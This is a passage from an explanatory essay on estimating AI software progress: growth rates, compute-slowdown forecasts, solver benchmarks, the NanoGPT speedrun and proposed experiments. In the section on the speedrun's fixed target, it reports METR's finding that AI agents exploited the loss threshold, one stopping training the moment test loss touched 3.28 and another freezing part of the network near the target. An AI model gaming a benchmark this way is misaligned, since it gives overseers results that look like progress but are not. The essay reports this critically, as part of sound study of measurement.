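| 2× | 32× | 3.3 |
| 3× | 243× | 2.8 |
| 10× | 100,000× | 1.9 |
| 50× | about 310 million× | 1.3 |

After five years, the highest estimate of A is about ten million times the lowest. The forecast dates for reaching a fixed threshold differ by only two years, because the time to reach it depends on the logarithm of the growth. The rate therefore affects these dates much less than it affects forecasts of software quality in a given year.

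However, the spread between forecasts grows in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude to be gained. For a millionfold increase, the forecasts range from 2.6 to 6.6 years. Cotra's forecast covered a much larger increase, so an error in her rate that looked modest shifted her forecast by more than a decade.

### Constant in time, or constant because research grew steadily

"Software improves 3× a year" can mean two things. The rate could depend only on time, in which case software will keep tripling every year whatever companies spend. Or software could have tripled each year because research staff and compute grew steadily, in which case it will keep tripling only if that growth continues. Both readings fit the past equally well, but they lead to different forecasts if staff and compute start to grow faster or more slowly.

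The research equation shows the size of the difference. With Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, research input grows at a continuous rate of 1.15 and the returns to research, r, are 0.96. To illustrate, suppose the growth rate of research compute halves from 1.3 to 0.65 while staff numbers keep growing as before:

research input growth = 0.67 × 0.65 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 0.72

software progress = 0.96 × 0.72 = 0.69, or about 2× a year

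A forecaster who assumes the rate depends only on the date would still predict 3× per year. At the new rate of 2× per year, software quality would grow 32-fold over five years instead of 243-fold.

The rate would fall gradually, at a speed that depends on β. Half of the decline would happen in the first eight or nine months if β is 1, but would take more than two years if β is 0.3. A forecaster could therefore see software progress stay close to its old rate for a year after compute growth slowed and wrongly conclude that the two were unrelated.

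A slowdown in compute can reduce the growth of effective compute both directly and by slowing software progress. Suppose training compute had been growing 4× a year and slows to 2×, and research compute slows too. If software progress stays at 3× a year, effective compute grows 6× a year and reaches about 7,800 times its starting level after five years. If software progress also slows, to 2× a year, effective compute grows 4× a year and reaches about 1,000 times that level.

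### What happens to time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a forecast on this second meaning. They predict METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In their model, time horizon depends on effective training compute, and software progress follows the research equation with experimental compute as the only input. Once software progress has settled to a steady rate:

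time horizon growth = e × (1 + r) × growth in research and training compute

Here e is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. The 1 in brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and r is the indirect effect of more experiments. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that e is constant too. In that case, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

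This method doesn't require an estimate of A. The forecaster divides past growth in time horizons by past growth in compute, then multiplies the ratio by expected compute growth. Errors in measuring software progress therefore don't affect the forecast, provided that compute drives that progress.

The team checked whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods barely change. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark. Adjusting for models trained on an inefficient amount of data raised this to 95%. But the data cover only two families, the team inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and the larger models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts.

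The forecast of future compute is based on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and on the assumption that growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute growth slows noticeably from about 2028, so models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay grows to seven years at 80% reliability because less of the progress towards that harder milestone happens before the slowdown.

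The assumption that only compute limits research is debatable, and it rules out a software intelligence explosion. But including human researchers changes the forecast little. In a rough calculation where staff growth continues, halving compute growth lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation seems to give labour the 0.67 weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, and correcting the weights would bring the fall closer to 50%. AI systems that do research are a bigger uncertainty, because their numbers could grow much faster than human staff.

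Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When the team let e fall as compute rises, which fits the model families slightly better, the forecast delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. But time horizons may have started doubling faster in 2024. If compute growth did not speed up at the same time, the ratio the method relies on has already changed, and the forecast dates could be too late.

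The model can also be used in reverse to estimate software progress. Dividing the growth in time horizons by e (about 0.45) gives the growth in effective compute. Subtracting the growth in training compute leaves about 3.5× a year for software, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Ho's list of estimates gives this as 3×. The estimate relies on the same two model families for e.

### How current forecasters treat the rate

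Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, surveyed estimates of software and compute growth in May 2025. He found software progress of mostly 2.5× to 3.5× a year on text prediction and broad knowledge tests, and more than 10× on mathematics and coding. Comparing models of similar compute from successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen family gave about 4×. He settled on 4×, then raised the continuously compounded rate by a third to allow for improvements that save more compute in larger training runs. This gave 6.3× a year for software, alongside 4.5× for training compute.

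He expected growth in training compute to fall to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031, and growth in the number of frontier researchers to fall from 50% to 10% a year as companies reached the limits of investment. Suppose research compute follows training compute and the inputs have Ho and Whitfill's weights. The continuous growth rate of research input would then fall by about 70%. With r unchanged and no extra help from AI, software progress would eventually drop from 6.3× to 1.7× a year. A forecast that kept software progress at 6.3× would have effective compute growing nearly 10× a year, instead of less than 3×.

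Help from AI could more than make up for this, and it is central to several forecasting models. In Epoch AI's GATE model, which simulates AI's effects on the economy, AI automates work and the proceeds pay for more compute, which feeds further automation. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI systems speed up their own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model did, largely because it assumed smaller gains from AI help before that point. Forecasts can therefore depend as much on how the rate changes as on its current value.

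According to the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), growth in effective compute in its model now varies with AI automation, the number of human researchers and the supply of compute. For display, the model converts effective compute into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In this conversion, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and software adds a "(currently) constant" number of points a year.

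The project sets this conversion so that it reproduces the index's current level of 161 and its current growth of 15 points a year. If compute and software both continue on trend, a wrong estimate of software progress therefore doesn't change the forecast, and the index rises 15 points next year whether software improves 3× or 10×. The estimate matters if either departs from its trend. Suppose training compute had been growing 4× a year and then stopped, while software progress somehow continued unchanged. The index would rise by about 6.6 points a year if software had been improving 3×, and by about 9.4 if it had been improving 10×.

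The August update also corrected a mistake that is easy to make with a measured rate. The project had calibrated its model as if human researchers were achieving current progress alone. AI systems already help them a little, so effective compute had grown faster than the project assumed, and the project underestimated how much growth each recent gain in capability had required. The model combined this underestimate with AI help in future progress, which made its forecast dates too early.

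Lifland adds that the model still treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. He guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast a little, at least if synthetic data proves hard to rely on.

### How long a constant rate remains usable

The August update calls steady exponential growth "a reasonable default assumption for many metrics in AI". Growth in the project's fuller model also looks roughly exponential for some time, and becomes faster than exponential only as AI systems approach full automation of coding.

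The default of assuming a constant rate works over short periods because drift in the rate causes little error at first. If the assumed rate is right at the start but the true rate then drifts, the error in the logarithm of A grows with the square of time, whereas if the average is wrong, the error grows in proportion to time. The table compares two illustrative mistakes. In the first, software improves 10× a year and the forecaster assumes 3×. In the second, software starts out improving 3× a year, as assumed, but its continuous rate rises by 0.2 every year.

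| Length of forecast | A is too low by, if the average is wrong | A is too low by, if the rate drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3× | 1.1× |
| 2 years | 11× | 1.5× |
| 5 years | 410× | 12× |
| 10 years | 170,000× | 22,000× |

For the first few years of a forecast, getting the average rate right matters far more than knowing whether the rate is constant. By ten years, drift in the rate is enough by itself to make the forecast useless. A sudden change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can spoil even a one-year forecast.

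Some forecasts hold for any positive rate of progress. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare developers whose spending on compute grows exponentially with others whose budgets stay fixed. They use one constant factor for progress in algorithms and data "for simplicity". On any measure with a maximum, such as a test score out of 100%, the developers with fixed budgets eventually catch up, because better software and hardware bring everyone close to the maximum. They catch up even if leading companies keep many of their innovations secret, as long as some progress reaches everyone. The rate determines how long this takes.

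Most forecasts estimate when AI will reach some capability, and the rate of progress could easily change within the period they cover. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt extended a trend in which time horizons double every 170 days. On that trend, AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability were about four years away. He had little confidence in extrapolating that far, because growth in compute would probably start slowing towards the end of the period, while automated research might already be speeding progress up.

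## What would a finer measure of software quality look like?

A finer measure would record software quality at many dates, instead of averaging its rate of progress. To build it, researchers would train models with the methods of 2018, 2019 and so on, using several amounts of compute, and find how much compute each year's methods need to reach the same capability. They would also pair each year's methods with each year's training data, to separate the effects of the two. No such record exists for language models, but people in other fields have built similar records by rerunning old programs.

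### Rerunning old software

Companies plan routes, schedules and production with solvers, programs that find the cheapest plan satisfying a list of constraints. In integer programming, some quantities in the plan must be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder than in linear programming, where the quantities can be fractions. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company behind the solver CPLEX, ran successive versions of it on the same machine and the same large collection of integer problems. Between 1991 and 2007, the software became about 29,000 times faster. That averages 1.9× a year, but progress was uneven. One version from the late 1990s was roughly ten times as fast as the version before it, because its developers had finally implemented decades of published theory.

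In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period. Better algorithms made linear programming about 9 times faster and integer programming about 50 times faster, while computers became about 20 times faster. Over two decades, the algorithmic gains average only 12% and 22% a year. Koch and colleagues warn that these figures understate progress, since modern solvers take seconds on many problems that the old ones can't finish in any reasonable time, and a speedup can't be calculated without a finishing time for both. Estimates for AI have the same problem when early methods can't reach a hard threshold.

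SAT solvers decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

In all these studies, the researchers decided which program ran on which problem. With a regression on published language models, researchers have to infer what each model would have achieved with different compute, and the answer depends on a scaling exponent that selection bias may distort. When two solvers run on the same problem and computer, the speed-up is simply one running time divided by the other. The choice of problems still matters a lot, because the speed-up varies enormously between them and developers tune their solvers to well-known test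 sets.

Training a language model costs far more than running a solver, so few people retrain old models. Hernandez and Brown's retrained image classifiers and the MIT team's transformer experiments come closest, but each covers only a few designs. A public contest has produced a much longer series of designs.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The rules, in Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), fix the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips), the training and test text, and the loss the model must reach (3.28). The contest started in May 2024 from Andrej Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes to train. By March 2026, the record was 1.43 minutes.

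Every record has a date, so we can calculate a separate rate for each part of the contest:

| Period | Training time in minutes | New records | Average cut per record | Yearly rate of speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May to 4 October 2024 | 45 to 24.9 | 2 | 26% | 5.3× |
| 4 October 2024 to 26 January 2025 | 24.9 to 2.93 | 18 | 11% | about 950× |
| 26 January to 18 July 2025 | 3.01 to 2.82 | 6 | 1.1% | 1.15× |
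| 18 July to 24 October 2025 | 2.82 to 2.35 | 14 | 1.3% | 2.0× |
| 24 October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.35 to 1.43 | 37 | 1.3% | about 3.6× |

The last rate assumes a mid-March date. Other dates in the month give 3.2× to 4.1×. The third row starts at 3.01 because the organisers re-timed the standing record after changing the timing rules and updating the software. The rule changes alone added about four seconds, more than the next three records saved. Ignoring the re-timing would therefore underestimate progress in that period.

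The rate averaged 6.8× a year over the whole contest, but it was not constant. Contestants made most of the gain in under four months and then hardly improved the record for half a year.

Much of the early burst came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to help classify the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Only one of the first 20 introduced a new idea, the Muon optimiser. The others applied or adapted existing techniques, such as rotary encoding of word positions. A third of the later records contained new ideas. The contest therefore resembles CPLEX in the late 1990s, when published theory entered the code all at once.

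The dates in the table are therefore when someone first used each technique in the contest, which may be years after its invention. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, who led the MIT experiments, instead treats the starting model as typical of 2019, the year of GPT-2, and spreads the gain over seven years, which gives about 1.6× a year. Both calculations use the same contest. Someone would have to date every technique by its invention and rerun the training code in that order to find the path of A between 2019 and 2024.

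### Time saved and operations saved

The speedrun measures time, which contestants can also reduce without raising A by using the chips better. Gundlach had AI tools estimate the operations behind each record and concluded that better chip use contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest. This looks a little low, because upgrading the software library PyTorch in October 2024, storing some numbers less precisely and speeding up communication between chips together saved about 1.2×. Other changes may have made the chips less efficient, or his estimate may be slightly off.

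The distinction matters much more over the longer period since 2019. According to METR, Parker Whitfill estimates that the time needed to match GPT-2 on fixed hardware has fallen 707-fold, but that the number of operations needed has fallen by only about 1.6× to 1.7× a year, close to Gundlach's figure. Over seven years, the reduction in operations is 27× to 41×. Whitfill's 707-fold estimate is probably the source of the 700-fold rise in A that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example. If so, much of that rise came from running operations faster, and A as defined by training compute grew far less.

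### Progress per hour of research

The most interesting regularity in the table is the average cut per record. It was between 1.1% and 1.3% in each of the last three periods, even though the yearly rate tripled. Progress sped up because people submitted records more often. (The regularity may be partly a matter of habit, if contestants tend to submit once they have saved a second or two.)

In a July study, METR (2026) tried to measure how much work went into these records. It interviewed two prolific contestants and had an AI model estimate the hours spent on every submission from the code and discussion, for an estimated total of 1,650 hours. Since January 2025, each 1% improvement has taken roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, with no clear upward trend. Before then, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques, a 1% improvement cost around $200.

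Unlike an average growth rate, this result helps estimate β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Training speed roughly doubled while the cost of each further 1% gain stayed the same, so METR infers that β was close to zero over this range. Taken literally, that would make the returns to research almost unlimited, but METR doubts that the cost would stay the same over a wider range.

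The estimate of hours is also weak. The AI model estimated about seven hours for a record on which one contestant reported spending 40, because the code doesn't show how many ideas failed. The total also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers gave contestants ideas. But the result suggests that software progress can depend on how much research people do, rather than happening at a fixed rate per year.

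The slow period in 2025 fits this reading. After it ended, contestants found modest improvements instead of one breakthrough. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 of them, the largest saving about four seconds. By its rough estimates, changes to the model and its training saved 19 seconds and engineering saved another nine.

### A broader target

Karpathy's nanochat has a broader goal. Its *Leaderboard* page ranks entries by how quickly they outperform the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on a combined score from 22 tests. Entrants again use eight H100 chips. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that training took 3.04 hours, compared with a week in 2019, and that the cost was falling about 2.5× a year.

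Karpathy's figure is too high as an estimate of software progress, because cheaper chips account for part of it. Byrnes's rough breakdown leaves 1.7× a year for algorithms and data. The figure is also only an average between two dates. A leaderboard with many dated entries would reveal more, as long as the organisers kept the test and hardware fixed.

Nanochat provides a useful check on the speedrun. Karpathy says that many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun's code, so those changes seem to help a larger model do better on reasoning and knowledge tests, as well as help a small one reach a particular loss.

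### One small model and one loss

Still, a contest with a fixed target rewards whatever reaches it. In its July study, METR gave AI agents the 78th record, which takes 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 improving it. One agent's version stopped training as soon as the test loss touched 3.28. Another froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer would have rejected both as too brittle. He would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

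Random variation between runs can also look like progress. The best scores of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, improved during METR's experiment, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final code. If someone tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the fastest run, that run will often have been lucky. Human contestants have to provide enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target, but the organisers waived this for changes that only affect engineering. Records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, turned out to have an average loss of 3.281. The organisers let them stand because they attributed the difference to an unrelated change.

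The rules also exclude some real progress. In January 2025, a contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, by changing how the program splits text into tokens. The result didn't count because the rules fix the tokens. Contestants also can't choose better training text, so the speedrun gives no direct evidence about progress in data.

The biggest limitation is scale. The organisers have tried the contest's methods on larger models, which gives some idea of whether the gains last:

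| Version of the methods | Gain with 124 million parameters | Gain with a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 3.4× to 3.8× in time | 2.5× in cost, with 1.5 billion parameters |
| January 2025 | 15× in time | 12× in time, with 350 million parameters |

Most of the gain remained, but it was smaller for the larger model both times. The comparison isn't exact, because the larger models had different targets, and the one with 1.5 billion parameters had to match GPT-2's score on a common-sense test. The MIT team found the opposite pattern for the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. Jordan and colleagues agree that some of the contest's methods are unlikely to work at scale, especially those that impose additional structure on the network.

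Muon is encouraging, since developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are far larger than the contest's models. But it is only one example, and METR classed it as the kind of breakthrough that contestants rarely make. Even the larger tests in the table provide little evidence about models that cost millions of dollars to train.

### Experiments that would repair the average

In their November 2025 article, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing records and should run experiments. They propose measuring how much software progress comes from data and how much compute limits research, and testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones.

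An experiment that varied the training data would help avoid mistaking better text for a better algorithm. Researchers would train old and new methods on both old and new datasets, much as Fichte and colleagues tested combinations of solvers and computers. Suppose old methods need 16 units of compute to reach some capability with old data. New methods alone reduce this to 8, and new data alone to 4. If using both reduces it to 2, their gains multiply. If using both reduces it to 1, each makes the other more valuable, and part of the gain can't be attributed to either alone.

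The GPT-2 replications show why the crossing is necessary. According to Gundlach, Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on the common-sense test with fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original. OpenAI probably trained on the same text about ten times over, while Karpathy used fresh text. Gundlach therefore suspects that better text alone would give only a 2× to 4× gain, with the rest of the tenfold difference coming from a larger dataset and better use of it. Adding the full tenfold gain to the speedrun raises his estimate from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year, so the uncertainty about data matters as much as the speedrun result.

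To learn how much compute limits research, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. At present, a company may get better results because it has more compute, or have more compute because its researchers are better. Random budgets would separate these explanations and show how strongly progress responds to research input, which a series built from an average can't do. (Correcting the bias in the scaling exponent would take a different experiment, in which chance decides the size of the final training run.)

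Such a trial would need many participants. If doubling a team's compute increased its progress by 20%, but progress typically differed by 50% between teams with equal compute, the trial would need about 100 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Few organisations could recruit 200 good research teams.

AI agents are easier to recruit. METR's runs are the closest thing to such an experiment published in 2026, because they recorded how an agent's results improved with spending. At up to $10,000 a run, 200 runs would cost at most $2 million. The newer agents kept finding improvements as they spent thousands of dollars, but the best final result was only about 1.5% faster than the starting record. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also ran agents on a version of the speedrun in 2026. Its agents were good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they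 needed new human records to keep improving. Compute may therefore affect such agents quite differently from how it affects human researchers.

The speedrun may also be the wrong place to look for a compute shortage. METR's two interviewees had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That could easily be false for research on large models, where a single test may cost more than the whole contest has cost so far.

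The third experiment would test the assumption that A has one value at every scale, but it would be expensive at large scales. For example, it could pair methods from five different years with datasets from five different years and train every combination at four scales, each ten times larger than the last. If the largest runs use 10²² FLOP, the 100 runs would cost about $600,000, assuming an H100 chip costs $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. If the largest runs use 10²⁶ FLOP, they would cost about $6 billion. A fair comparison would also require tuning the old methods, which would add to both totals.

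An outside institute could afford a fairly detailed record of software quality up to the scale of large models from a few years ago. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few companies have enough compute to run experiments at the frontier. They also worry that experiments would have to rely on the same questionable equations as existing estimates, and they don't expect the results to settle the debate about a software intelligence explosion.

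One reader of their article found it hard to imagine what data they could want that machine learning research doesn't already cover. The reader would rather study the obstacles to automating research, such as how well AI systems learn from few examples or apply what they know to new situations. Such studies would help predict when AI systems could do the research, but they wouldn't measure past software progress.

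Researchers publish a huge number of comparisons between methods. Most of them test a new method against a recent one, at whatever scale the team could afford, and published results favour methods that worked. The gains they report can't simply be multiplied together, as the MIT team found with its retro transformer. Existing papers are a good source of methods, but someone still has to test those methods together.

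### Natural variation in compute

Whitfill's cheaper alternative is to look for events unrelated to software quality that changed how much compute laboratories used. Suppose two equally good laboratories plan training runs of the same size, but a late delivery of chips forces one to train with half the compute. The difference between the finished models then shows what the extra compute contributed. With enough such cases, researchers could estimate the scaling exponent without selection bias and recalculate software progress from the historical data.

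Good cases may be hard to find. Restrictions on chip exports, for example, reduce the compute available to Chinese companies but also give them a strong reason to develop more efficient methods. The restrictions would then affect both compute and software, which would bias the comparison again. Even a late delivery works only if the laboratory doesn't use the wait to improve its methods and the shortage doesn't stop it from running experiments that would have improved them. Researchers would need to know what the laboratory had planned and how much compute it actually used, which companies rarely disclose.
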